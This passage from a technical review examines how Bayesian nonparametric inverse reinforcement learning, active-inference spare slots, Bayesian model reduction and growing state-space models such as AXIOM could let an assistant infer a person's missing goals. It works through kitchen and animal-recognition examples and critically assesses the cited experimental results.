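| α = 10, 300 sweeps | 2 | 4 | 0.547 |
| Third goal added, default grid | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Third goal added, another grid | 3 | 3 (unstable) | 0.48 |

Besides choosing α, a user has to decide how long to run the sampler. At 300 sweeps, all values of α from 1 to 5 gave the same wrong answer, and the best grouping had twice the true number of goals. The main run had settled on two goals by about sweep 250, but the run with α = 5 in the sensitivity test still had three after 300. A user with real data wouldn't know the true number of goals, so they couldn't tell from the count alone whether the sampler had finished.

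Even a perfect grouping doesn't guarantee that the goals are right. After scaling the true and recovered weights to length one, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.355 between them in the main run. Two unrelated sets of weights, at right angles to each other, would be 1.414 apart. That distance of 1.355 is hard to reconcile with their statement that the sampler recovered the relevant weights accurately. Part of the error may come from the default grid, which contained no blue objects, so the agents' behavior gave no evidence of their weight for blue.

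The third agent liked black objects and disliked green ones. Katupilla and Lakshminath say the sampler found the correct number of goals in every run. But they also say that on the second grid it found three only temporarily, then repeatedly merged the agents that liked blue and black, whose movements overlapped too much to separate. Raising α as far as 15 on the default grid did not improve the grouping. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the system observes, it will treat them as one and may help with the wrong goal when the situation changes.

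Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the work among several processors, which created spurious goals. Each processor adjusted the weights separately, and the program merged two versions of a goal only if they differed by no more than a millionth. With 16 processors, it reported 16 to 18 goals instead of two. The researchers attribute the extra goals to this merging rule and propose adjusting all the weights in one place.

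This is a small study in one simulated environment, with 20 or 30 demonstrations per experiment. Larger problems take a lot of computation with this family of methods. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe nonparametric Bayesian methods as hard to apply when states and actions vary continuously. Their method groups demonstrations with similar behaviour, without needing the number of groups in advance, then learns a reward function for each group. It can also adapt to unfamiliar behaviour without full retraining. Grouping by behaviour may reveal a new kind of behaviour before any reward function explains it, but it does not separate people who do the same thing for different reasons.

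### New weightings and new features

Every goal the sampler can draw is a list of 16 weights for the same 16 features. The sampler can therefore infer a preference for black objects without anyone listing that goal in advance. It cannot infer that someone cares how heavy the objects are, because heaviness is not one of the features and the method cannot add new ones.

Adding goals may hide a missing feature. Suppose someone avoids the red objects on a grid because they are noisy, but the model has no feature for noise. The sampler can add a goal with a negative weight on red, which will predict the person's path well on this grid. On another grid, where the red objects are quiet and the green ones are noisy, the same goal will predict the wrong path.

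Choi and Kim note that a designer could give every state-action pair its own feature. Weights on these features could then express any reward function over those pairs. But the weight for one square would carry no information about any other square, and noise would still be missing if the state description didn't include it.

The Indian buffet process is a related prior for things that can have several properties at once. Each thing is a customer at a buffet with infinitely many dishes, and its properties are the dishes it takes. A customer can take many dishes, whereas a customer in the Chinese restaurant process sits at only one table. Customer i takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with a probability equal to the number of them who took it, divided by i, and then tries an average of α/i new dishes.

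Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published a year after their first paper, uses this process to build features. An expert supplies basic yes-or-no features, which are the customers. The dishes are composite features, which join basic features or their negations with "and", such as "within three squares of one colour and not within two squares of another". Since each basic feature can appear, appear negated or be absent, ten of them allow up to 59,049 combinations. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, Hahn and Zoubir (2017) call this feature selection rather than feature learning. That description is too narrow, because the method can create new combinations, though only from features the expert has listed.

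Choi and Kim tested the method on 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco. The basic features were road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the street was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The method learned, for example, that drivers avoid hard left turns. It predicted 86.3% of turns correctly and 48.7% of the routes by distance. A similar method that used only the basic features reached 85.0% and 46.9%, and assuming drivers take the shortest path reached 77.1% and 32.9%. Most of the improvement over the shortest path therefore didn't require new combinations of features. If a driver avoided a street because it often floods, the model could only attribute this to features such as the street's speed limit or number of lanes.

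Hahn and Zoubir use the Indian buffet process to learn features from observations. Their model treats each observation as a weighted sum of hidden features, and each feature favours particular actions. They applied it to laser measurements of the surroundings of a real car in a traffic jam. The model learned 31 features, some of which correspond to a slower car ahead and favour braking, and it predicted 74.3% of the driver's actions in the test data. They chose the test data at random from measurements taken ten times a second, so many test examples were probably almost identical to training examples. The model has no reward function, so it can predict that the driver will brake but doesn't represent what the driver wants, which an assistant would need to help in some other way.

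*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines learned features with a growing number of goals. One neural network turns the given description of each state into learned features shared by all goals. Each goal has its own smaller network that turns these features into a reward, and the Chinese restaurant process determines when to add another goal. In principle, such a system could learn the cup's distance from the table if that distance could be calculated from its inputs, so it is less limited to known features than methods with fixed weightings. It still can't learn about anything its inputs leave out, and Bighashdel and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Demonstrations also have to show that the feature matters, whereas some robots learn a missing feature by asking a person to teach it.

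### Applications to people

The taxi and traffic data come from real drivers, but neither experiment withheld a goal to see whether the system would add it. Choi and Kim gave their model the destination of every trip, so it did not have to infer where the driver was going.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that grouped students by the reward functions that seemed to explain their behaviour. The study used 17 discrete features and expectation-maximisation clustering, which usually requires the number of groups in advance. It shows that differences in reward can describe real people, but it doesn't test a growing list of goals.

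In a larger experiment, *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?*, Maske, Kieson and colleagues (2016) used a method derived from the Dirichlet process to teach people to load a truck with a scale-model excavator. They recorded skilled operators doing the task and divided it into subgoals. They replaced random sampling with a simpler rule that creates a new cluster whenever a data point is more than a set distance from the centre of every existing one. The system then used the subgoals to instruct 113 participants. Instruction significantly improved their completion times, safety and retention of the skill.

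The distance rule is a flawed way to find missing goals because an unusual arm position can create a subgoal whether the operator intended it or swung the arm too far by mistake. Maske and colleagues measured how well the participants performed, which the instructions could improve even if the subgoals didn't match what the skilled operators had in mind.

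## A model with spare slots that are filled or pruned

A designer can also make room for new goals in advance by giving the model hidden states that don't yet mean anything. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) tried this in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, with a simulated agent that learns to recognise animals. Some of its hidden states represent animals it already knows. The rest are spare slots, which predict every observation about equally well until the agent uses them for something new. After learning, the agent can work out which slots it needed and clear the others.

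### A column that predicts nothing in particular

In each trial, the agent sees one animal, which is large or small, grey or colourful, and has wings or gills. Each of the eight possible combinations belongs to one animal, such as the hawk, the minnow or the sturgeon. The agent's likelihood matrix, written A in many papers, has a column for each animal with the probability of each feature given that animal. The sturgeon's column has high probabilities for "large", "grey" and "gills".

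To make the agent ignorant of sturgeons, Smith and colleagues replaced the sturgeon column with a flat one, which gives both values of every feature a probability of about one half. Any combination of the three features then has a probability of about 1/8. The features of an animal the agent knows are more probable under that animal's own column. For example, if each known column gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal's own value of each feature, a minnow's combination of small, grey and gilled has a probability of 0.86 under the minnow column, about seven times as high as under the flat one.

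A sturgeon differs from a minnow only in size. The minnow column gives it a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045, and no other known animal's column gives a higher one. The flat column gives 0.125, almost three times as much. If all the animals are equally common, the spare slot is now the most probable explanation.

This comparison works only if the agent knows the other animals precisely. If their columns gave their own features a probability of 0.75, the minnow column would give the sturgeon a probability of 0.14, slightly more than the flat column, and the agent would probably mistake the sturgeon for an unusual minnow. The two columns would tie if that 0.75 were about 0.81.

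In the kitchen, a flat slot gives each of the four possible actions a probability of 0.25. The random chooser had the same likelihood, but a spare slot is on the list with tea and coffee, so it has a posterior of its own. It also has an answer to Barnard's question about the penny. Under a flat slot, the probability of heads is one half, and the agent can revise that number later. If the slot starts with a prior of 1%, the cat-feeding actions change the probabilities as follows:

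| Actions seen | Tea | Coffee | Spare slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 32.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 8.7% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 3.4% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 1.0% | 65.7% |

After five actions, the slot's posterior is about 66%, compared with 99.3% for cat-feeding when a designer had listed it. The slot's posterior rises more slowly because the slot gives each action a probability of only 0.25, while cat-feeding gives it 0.60. Tea still ends at 33% instead of 97%, which gives the assistant a reason not to switch on the kettle.

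The 1% prior is roughly what the agent would learn on its own. In later simulations, Smith and colleagues let the agent count how often each hidden state occurs. If tea, coffee and the spare slot each start with one count, then after 99 episodes of tea and coffee the spare slot has a prior of 1/102. The Dirichlet process with α = 1 gave a new goal a prior of 1/100. Smith and colleagues describe their method as a bounded form of nonparametric Bayes, with a fixed maximum number of states.

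### How counting gives the slot a meaning

Once the slot has a substantial posterior probability, ordinary parameter learning learns which actions go with it. In the two-goal kitchen, the counting rule credited nearly all the cat-feeding to tea. With the slot added, the same rule credits about 3.3 of the five counts to the slot and 1.7 to tea.

Suppose all five actions are of one kind, handling cat food, and the slot starts with a count of 1 for each of the four kinds of action. After the episode, its count for handling cat food is 4.3 and the other three are still 1, so the probability of handling cat food under the slot rises from 0.25 to 0.59. If the slot's prior and the other columns stay the same, the next time the person feeds the cat, the slot's probability reaches 78% after three actions, compared with 22% in the first episode.

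The starting counts determine how fast this happens. If the slot began with a count of 10 for each action, the same episode would raise the probability of handling cat food only to 0.31. High starting counts keep one strange episode from distorting the slot, but the assistant then needs more examples to learn a real goal.

Two spare slots with identical columns would always have the same posterior and receive the same counts, so they could never come to represent different things. Smith and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the flat columns. Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, explaining that the noise breaks the symmetry between slots. Chance then determines which slot represents which animal. An assistant built this way would represent a recurring pattern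 in, say, slot 3, without a label such as "feeding the cat".

### Learning unknown animals

Smith and colleagues tested the agent by having it name the animal it saw, either specifically or just as "bird" or "fish". It preferred a correct specific answer most and a wrong answer least, so the general answer was the safe choice when it was unsure. With all eight columns intact, it named every animal correctly in 32 trials. When it could only tell birds from fish, it gave the correct general answer in all 32 trials.

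In the main experiments, they made one or more columns flat and showed the agent 2,000 animals. During this phase, the agent couldn't answer and nobody told it what it was seeing. They then tested versions of the agent from various points in the learning phase on 20 examples of each animal.

With only the sturgeon unknown, the agent first reached 100% accuracy after about 50 animals. If all eight animals came up equally often, about six of those 50 were sturgeons. With two unknown animals, a parakeet and a minnow, it needed more examples and reached a mean accuracy of 98.75% over eight runs. With all four birds unknown, six of eight runs ended between 92.5% and 98.8%. The other two ended at 72.5% because the agent failed to learn one of the birds. It had learned a single category of large birds, so it mostly mistook parrots for hawks.

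The earlier arithmetic suggests how this can happen. After a few hawks, a slot's column only weakly favours "large", "grey" and "wings". A parrot differs from a hawk only in colour, so the half-learned hawk column may fit it better than a flat column does. The parrot's counts then go to the hawk slot, which makes its column even less specific about colour. An assistant could likewise merge two missing goals that involve similar actions, such as feeding the cat and feeding the dog.

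Another test checked whether the agent would fill a slot unnecessarily. The agent knew seven animals and saw only those for 80 trials, and its spare slot stayed unused. It then saw a hawk, the one animal it didn't know, in 20 more trials, and the slot took on the hawk's features. The agent also left its spare slots unused when it started with four, five or six known animals and saw nothing new.

Smith and colleagues also tested the agent when it started out knowing only the difference between birds and fish. It learned the specific animals to an accuracy of 93–98% in seven of eight runs. In the eighth, it merged the pigeon and the parakeet into "small birds" and reached 84.4%. When it started with no knowledge, it averaged 81%. In both conditions, it began naming specific animals well before it could do so accurately. When it started with the bird–fish distinction, it began after roughly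 50–100 trials, and its accuracy kept rising gradually over the next 1,000. An assistant that learned this way would start to act on a new goal while still often confusing it with another.

In a final experiment, the agent had to judge whether an animal could be seen from a distance, which was true only of large, colourful ones. It knew that the answer was yes for whale sharks, but it had never encountered a parrot. When it was shown parrots with learning switched off, it answered yes every time. An assistant might also be useful before it has learned a new goal, if the right help depends on features the new goal shares with a familiar one. For example, it could fetch a clean bowl without knowing who will eat from it.

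### Deleting a state without refitting the model

Counts only increase, so an agent becomes more and more confident in its likelihood matrix, as Da Costa and colleagues point out. Spare slots also collect counts from observations that came from other states. Bayesian model reduction lets the agent test whether it would have done better with fewer states. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018) derive the method in *Bayesian model reduction* by applying Bayes' rule twice.

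Let θ be the unknown parameters, here how often each goal occurs, and y the data. The full and the reduced model have the same likelihood, P(y | θ), but different priors. The reduced prior forces some of the parameters to a fixed value, such as zero. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for each model:

posterior_full(θ) = P(y | θ) × prior_full(θ) ÷ evidence_full

posterior_reduced(θ) = P(y | θ) × prior_reduced(θ) ÷ evidence_reduced

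Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the likelihood. If we then multiply both sides by posterior_full(θ) and add up over all values of θ, the left side becomes 1, because a posterior sums to one. Rearranging gives the ratio of the two models' evidence:

evidence_reduced ÷ evidence_full = average of [prior_reduced(θ) ÷ prior_full(θ)], taken over posterior_full

The right side contains only the two priors and the posterior that the agent already has, so the agent doesn't need to go back to the data or learn the reduced model separately. This matters when there are many candidates. Eight slots, for example, allow 254 ways of keeping some but not all of them. In practice the full posterior is usually an approximation, which makes the ratio approximate too.

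For counts, the average has an exact formula. The prior over the goals' frequencies is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count per goal, and learning adds the number of times each goal occurred. Let a be the prior counts in the full model, a′ those in the reduced model, and n the observed uses. Then:

evidence_reduced ÷ evidence_full = [B(a) × B(a′ + n)] ÷ [B(a′) × B(a + n)]

B is the multivariate beta function, the number that makes a Dirichlet distribution sum to one. It equals Γ(a₁) × Γ(a₂) × … ÷ Γ(a₁ + a₂ + …), where Γ(k) is (k − 1)! for a positive whole number k.

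Suppose the model contains tea, coffee and feeding a neighbour's cat, with prior counts of (1, 1, 1). In 18 episodes, the person makes tea ten times and coffee eight times, and never feeds the cat, so the observed uses are (10, 8, 0). Deleting the third goal means setting its prior count to zero. Its factors in B(a′) and B(a′ + n) then cancel, which leaves:

B(1, 1, 1) = 1/2 and B(1, 1) = 1

B(11, 9) = 10! × 8! ÷ 19! and B(11, 9, 1) = 10! × 8! ÷ 20!

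The ratio is 1/2 × 20 = 10, so the evidence favours deletion by 10 to 1. A more direct calculation gives the same answer. The full model assigns the third goal's absence a probability of 2/3 in the first episode, and this rises to 3/4 in the second, 4/5 in the third and so on as observations of the other goals accumulate. The product of these fractions over 18 episodes is 1/10, while the reduced model assigns the absence a probability of 1 throughout.

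A single cat-feeding episode would rule out the reduced model. A goal with a prior count of exactly zero can't occur under that model, so it gives any data containing the episode a probability of zero, however many tea episodes the data also contain.

### Clearing slots after learning from scratch

Smith and colleagues applied reduction to an agent that started with eight blank columns. They showed it between two and seven different animals, 250 times each, while it learned what the animals looked like and how often each occurred. It then compared the full model with smaller ones, in which some animals were less probable than the rest, to find the columns it hadn't needed and make them flat again. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

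| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 6 (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | 7 (18 runs) |
| 5 | 80 | 6 (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | 5 (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (57 runs) |

With four or more animals, the right number was the most common result, though most runs with four animals got it wrong. With three, the agent usually merged two of them into a broader category such as "colourful fish", although the right model came second in 55 of the 100 runs. With two, it kept four or five slots because several had learned the same bird or the same fish.

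When Smith and colleagues gave the agent correct columns and let it learn only the frequencies, reduction found the right model in every run. The errors therefore came mainly from what the slots had learned, which no later comparison of frequencies could repair. The agent can learn duplicate states when all the columns start flat, because several slots can absorb the same bird before any of them represents it well. Earlier in the paper, Smith and colleagues argue that it can't learn duplicates, because it uses a new slot only when no existing one explains the observation better. That was true in the test with seven known animals.

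If an assistant's model mistakenly uses two slots for making tea, the assistant will still make tea, but the model will have one fewer slot for new goals. If the model instead merges feeding the cat and feeding the dog into one goal, the assistant may put out the wrong food.

### Goals a person has rarely

Someone who feeds the neighbour's cat in one episode out of 30 on average has a 54% chance of not feeding it in 18 episodes, so the kitchen record could easily come from a person who has this goal. Yet if the assistant considers both models equally probable beforehand, the odds of 10 to 1 against the goal will make it 91% sure that it can drop the goal.

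The odds are so high because the prior counts of (1, 1, 1) imply that each goal is about equally common. The third goal is rarer than that in the record, and the only alternative considered is deleting it. If the designer instead gives cat-feeding a prior count of 0.1, the evidence for deletion falls from 10:1 to about 1.3:1. The designer therefore has to specify in advance that a goal is rare in order to protect it. This is possible for a listed goal, but nobody knows how often the goal that eventually fills a spare slot will occur.

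Exact deletion has the opposite problem once a goal has any counts. An active-inference agent usually divides each episode among several goals, so even a goal the person doesn't have will collect a fraction of a count. Torzoni and colleagues avoid an exact zero by setting the prior count of a deleted state to 0.001. With this value, the kitchen record still gives odds of about 10 to 1 for deletion. If the assistant then sees one more, ambiguous episode and gives cat-feeding a probability of 5%, the extra 0.05 of a count changes the odds to 5 to 1 against deletion. One complete cat-feeding episode makes them about 95 to 1 against, and the person would have to go roughly 2,000 episodes without another before the evidence favoured deletion again. A rare goal is therefore most likely to be deleted before the person has shown any sign of it, and a spurious goal may be kept on very little evidence.

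Model evidence also doesn't measure how much a goal matters. Deleting the goal of fetching an inhaler during an asthma attack hardly changes how well the model predicts an ordinary week, but it makes the assistant useless when an attack comes. Smith and colleagues make a related point about organisms, for which the most accurate model isn't always the most adaptive. A designer could keep such a goal regardless of the evidence, but only if it is already on the list and someone has marked it as important.

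In the scheme of Smith and colleagues, a pruned slot becomes flat again, so the agent can relearn the goal if it sees enough new examples. Torzoni and colleagues instead remove the state altogether. Friston and colleagues note that the full model must contain every parameter of any model in the comparison, so reduction can't restore the removed state later.

### Spare slots in agents that act

The animal learner only watched, but the agent in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) explores a set of rooms for rewards, choosing which room to enter and where to look inside it. Two pairs of rooms have identical layouts. The agent starts with a model that allows more connections between places and observations than it needs, then uses reduction to prune them offline, without new observations. According to Neacsu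 and colleagues, this improved the agent's representation of the rooms, and its representations reflected the matching layouts. The method doesn't add states, so the agent would have to fit an unexpected kind of room into the model it began with.

Torzoni and colleagues test spare slots in an agent that also acts. The agent moves a weight along a simulated metal beam to bend it as much as possible, while the supports switch at random between three arrangements that it must infer from three noisy sensors. With five slots for the three arrangements, it did about as well over 100 runs as an agent with exactly three. Torzoni and colleagues report that only the slots that kept explaining recurring patterns became specialised, while the others stayed close to flat. This is a better result than the duplicates in the two-animal test, though this model had only two spare slots.

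Their pruning step was less open-ended because the researchers decided in advance to remove four of the ten positions in which the agent could place the weight. The step compared all 210 possible sets of four and used the evidence to choose which set to remove. The agent also chose where to place the weight, so the counts for each position partly reflected its own habits. An assistant that pruned this way could lose a kind of help because it had seldom offered it, even if the person would have welcomed it.

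### From animals to a person's goals

The basic mechanism applies to goals with little change. The hidden state becomes the goal, the features become the person's actions, and a flat column lets the assistant represent "none of these". This can work for a missing goal, such as feeding the cat, if it produces a distinctive pattern in actions the model already describes.

However, a column of action probabilities isn't a goal in the active-inference sense. After a few episodes, the slot records that the person tends to handle cat food, but not that they want the cat to be fed. If the cat food runs out, the column still predicts that the person will handle it, whereas a model of the goal could predict a trip to the shop. A spare slot for a goal would start with a flat preference distribution. Someone who doesn't care about any outcome has no reason to favour one action over another, so this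 slot would also initially give each action a probability of 0.25. But the agent couldn't fill it by counting alone. It would need inverse planning, which means inferring which goal would make the observed actions sensible. The animal experiments didn't involve this step.

The designer also limits the number of new goals, whereas the Dirichlet process has no such limit. When the slots are full, the counts from the next new goal go to whichever existing goals fit it least badly. Adding many more slots can cause another problem, because surplus slots led to duplicates in the two-animal test. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could compare models with different numbers of spare slots, but they don't test this.

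Rutar, de Wolff and van Rooij argue more broadly, in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (2022), that recent accounts of how the brain learns the structure of its models confuse structure learning with parameter estimation in a fixed state space, and that model expansion needs new formal methods. Filling a spare slot is parameter estimation of this kind. Smith and colleagues themselves call their method "effective" expansion, because the agent uses more states without the state space growing. The distinction makes little practical difference when a person's missing goal fits into a free slot, but it matters when the goal needs something the designer didn't build in.

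A missing feature is the clearest example. Smith and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, and leave learning them to future work. If song weren't one of those features, two birds that differed only in their song would have the same column, however many slots the agent had. Similarly, the household robot carrying the cup could fill a slot with the episodes in which someone pushes its arm down, but the slot couldn't represent the distance to the table.

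An assistant would also influence the evidence it learns from. If it switches on the kettle after the second action, the person may accept the tea and feed the cat later, and the episode will look like another instance of making tea. Smith and colleagues kept their agent passive so that it couldn't learn from feedback. They ask how an agent might choose actions that reveal the structure of its own model. To address this question, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* uses Bayesian model reduction to choose informative observations.

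None of these experiments modelled a person. The animals had fixed features and no beliefs or preferences, and each appeared far more often than many human goals come up. In the pruning tests, the agent saw each animal 250 times. An assistant would need almost five years to see that many examples of something a person does once a week.

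## Growing a state space as observations arrive

A designer who gives a model spare slots decides in advance how many new goals it can add. A model can also start with a single hidden state and add others when observations require them. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) compares pruning a large model with growing a small one. Pruning gives a generalist that designers can adapt to many uses, while growing gives a specialist for the situation at hand. The paper's model grows only when the causes of past observations can't explain a new observation, and it learns to play a small arcade game this way. Researchers at the AI company VERSES and several universities have been building models of this kind since 2023.

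### One more state, path or factor

In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston and colleagues build a model out of factors, states and paths, one observation at a time. A factor is a kind of hidden cause, such as the location of an object. Its states are the values it can take, and its paths are the ways it can change, such as moving left at every step. After each observation, the program compares the current model with versions that have one more state, path or factor.

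When the question is whether to add a state, the present model attributes the observation to the most probable state it already has, and the enlarged model attributes it to a new one. The log odds between them are:

ln [P(present model | observation) ÷ P(enlarged model | observation)] = ΔF + ΔG

ΔF is the difference in the models' log evidence, which the program estimates from variational free energy. ΔG is the difference in their log prior probabilities. If their sum is negative, the program keeps the enlarged model and starts from it when the next observation arrives.

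A new state begins with a small count for every possible outcome, 1/16 in most of the experiments, and the observation that prompted it then adds 1 to the count for that outcome. In the kitchen, with four kinds of action, if the person handled cat food once, the new state would predict cat food with a probability of 1.0625 ÷ 1.25, or 85%. If it started with a count of 1 for each action, like the spare slot, the probability would be 40%. With a starting count as low as 1/16, a single accidental action could be enough to define a goal.

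### A prior on growth

If both models have the same prior probability, ΔG is zero and the evidence alone decides. Friston and colleagues object that this treats every observation as equally likely to be new or familiar. Someone who has shown only two goals in 1,000 episodes is much less likely to show a third in the next episode than someone who has been observed twice. The Dirichlet process has a falling probability of novelty built in. Friston and colleagues take their prior from expected free energy instead, by treating the choice of a model as an action to score like any other. When the agent prefers no outcome over another, the score depends only on mutual information:

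I(state; observation) = H(observation) − H(observation | state)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so mutual information is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the observation, on average. Suppose a person has two equally common goals, making tea, which involves only tea things, and making coffee, which involves only coffee things. The mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. Adding a third, equally common goal of feeding the cat, which involves only cat food, raises it to ln 3, or 1.10. If the third goal is instead making drinks for guests, which involves tea things and coffee things equally often, the mutual information falls to 0.46.

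In the published algorithm, an enlarged model must both have more evidence than the present model and lose no mutual information. The algorithm would therefore reject the goal of making drinks for guests if each action were a separate observation. If each observation were a whole episode, a mixture of tea and coffee things could be distinctive enough to pass. Either way, this prior favours goals with distinctive behaviour over goals that share their actions with others.

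It also doesn't fully answer the objection that motivated it. If the person feeds the cat for the first time after nine episodes of tea and coffee, adding a state gives about 0.27 more mutual information than counting the episode as tea. After 99 episodes, the difference is about 0.05. The gain from adding a distinctive new state shrinks as the record grows, but it stays positive.

For their first test, Friston and colleagues add a second prior, which assumes a fixed total of 128 possible states. The probability that a new example comes from a familiar state is the proportion of states already found. With one state known, the odds are 127 to 1 in favour of a new state. The odds are even when the model has 64 states, and growth stops at 128. A designer who used this prior for a person's goals would have to guess how many goals the person has.

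### Digits, moving shapes and the Tower of Hanoi

The 128 states were styles of handwriting. The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Friston and colleagues gave the model the correct digit for each image, and the model inferred how many styles of writing each digit had. After 2,048 examples per digit, most digits had about 50 common styles and others that had occurred only once or twice. The model found the fewest styles for "1" and the most for "8".

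The model correctly identified 96.1% of the digits in 10,000 new images, compared with over 99% for the best machine-learning methods. Bayesian model reduction then removed about 65,000 of its 2.3 million parameters without lowering its accuracy. The model evidence for each image is more useful for detecting gaps, because it indicated how far to trust the answer. Accuracy rose to 100% for the few thousand images with the highest evidence. Low evidence is a warning that the posterior over the ten digits can't give. However, the experiment didn't test whether the model would detect a letter, because every test image showed a digit.

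In the second test, the model had to learn which variables it needed. Each image showed one of three shapes on a grid of 9×9 pixels. The training sequence moved the first shape up and down through nine vertical positions, then left and right through nine horizontal positions, and finally showed the other two shapes in the starting position. Using only the pixels and a reward signal, the model built one factor for vertical position, one for horizontal position and one for shape. It added whole variables, whereas a spare slot only adds a value to an existing variable.

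The sequence covered 19 of the 243 combinations of position and shape. The agent learned the rest by moving the shapes, choosing moves that would give it the most information about combinations it hadn't seen. Each shape earned a reward in a different place, and after about 300 trials the agent moved every shape to its rewarded place and left it there.

The third test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player rearranges coloured balls on three towers by moving only the top ball of a tower. The model was given every arrangement of three balls and every allowed move, and it learned a single factor with seven paths and 60 states, one state for each arrangement. (The paper's text gives 380 arrangements, but a figure shows 60, which is the number of ways to stack three different balls on three towers.) After practising moves whose results it was unsure of, the agent solved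 all 100 test problems when it planned five moves ahead. The model learned how the balls move, but it didn't have to infer what anyone wanted, because the experimenters supplied each target arrangement as a preference distribution.

### Why the order of the data matters

The word "supervised" in the paper's title refers mainly to the order of the examples. Order matters because a model given the frames of a video in random order would never learn that anything moves. Learning what a state looks like also requires information about how states change, while learning how they change requires recognising them. Friston and colleagues avoid this circular dependency by giving every factor a first path on which nothing changes, so the model can learn the states from still images before it learns the movements between them.

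New factors need an even stricter order. Each must appear while all earlier factors are in their first state, or the model can't identify which cause has changed. The program also stops testing new states for the latest factor once that factor has a second path, and it can't add paths to earlier factors once a further factor exists.

Friston and colleagues conclude that structure learning is "actually a structure teaching problem". They argue that everyday processes present observations in much of the right order, because things often stay still long enough to be seen before they move. But they acknowledge that their experiments relied on further constraints, such as showing every movement of one object before introducing the next.

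### AXIOM and its growth threshold

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without a prepared sequence of lessons. Its model has four parts, and each can grow. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a shared set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth uses an object's position, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action to predict the object's next motion and the reward.

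For each new data point, AXIOM finds the existing component that explains it best. It opens a new component if:

expected log probability under the best component < log probability under an empty component + log α

Here α has the same role as the concentration parameter in a Dirichlet process. Unlike the Chinese restaurant process, AXIOM's rule does not weight existing components by how much data they already explain, so a new component is as easy to add on the ten-thousandth frame as on the tenth. This would suit a person whose goals change late, but the number of components can grow quickly. AXIOM has a maximum number of components for each part of the model.

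Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge components in the part of its model that predicts motion and reward. It samples up to 2,000 of them, uses data generated from the model to find pairs that behave alike, and tests the merges one by one. It keeps a merge only if doing so lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about reward and the next motion. Merging lets the agent generalise from single events. For example, if it loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen in several places, it can combine these events into the rule that it loses points when the ball hits anywhere along the bottom edge.

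The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions pay off without modelling the game, and DreamerV3 trains a neural network to predict what will happen. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps. The table gives the mean total reward over ten runs, along with results for AXIOM without merging and without its reward for gaining information.

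| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
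| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest mean of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. In Cross and Drive it scored below both other agents, although the paper *AXIOM* claims that its reward was higher or on par in every game. AXIOM also had some advantages. Its developers designed the games around simple coloured objects, the form in which its model represents the world, and it received full-size images while the other two agents received smaller ones.

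Without merging, AXIOM scored much lower in Gold and Hunt, where it has to generalise across the screen. It did better in Cross, where early merging discouraged exploration. Removing the reward for information raised the mean score in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. According to the paper, this reward can lead the agent into informative situations where it loses points.

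In another experiment, the researchers changed the colour or shape of every object halfway through a game. AXIOM still recognised the objects when their shape changed. When only their colour changed, its growth rule created new types for the same objects, and AXIOM had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dipped before recovering.

### Choosing actions that separate rival models

Both systems add structure to explain observations they already have. *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, from December 2025, describes an agent that chooses its next observation to distinguish between rival structures. The agent faces three coloured balls and can see only the one it is looking at. It names a colour and learns whether the answer was correct. If the centre ball is red, the correct answer is the left ball's colour; if blue, the right ball's colour; and if green, green. The agent knows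 how looking and answering work, but not this rule.

Its expected free energy has an additional term:

G(action) = expected cost − information gain about states − information gain about parameters − information gain about models

Here the models are candidate rules. The agent uses Bayesian model reduction to calculate the probability of each rule from the counts it has collected so far. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome, adds it to the counts and recalculates the probabilities. The expected change in these probabilities is the information gain about models.

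Suppose two rules remain. Both depend on the centre ball, which is red, but under one the correct answer is the colour of the left ball, and under the other it is the colour of the right ball. If both of those balls are blue, any answer gets the same response under either rule, so the agent learns nothing about which rule is correct. If the left ball is blue and the right ball is green, the response to "blue" shows which rule is correct, so the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69.

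The agent commits to the most probable rule when the log odds in its favour pass a threshold:

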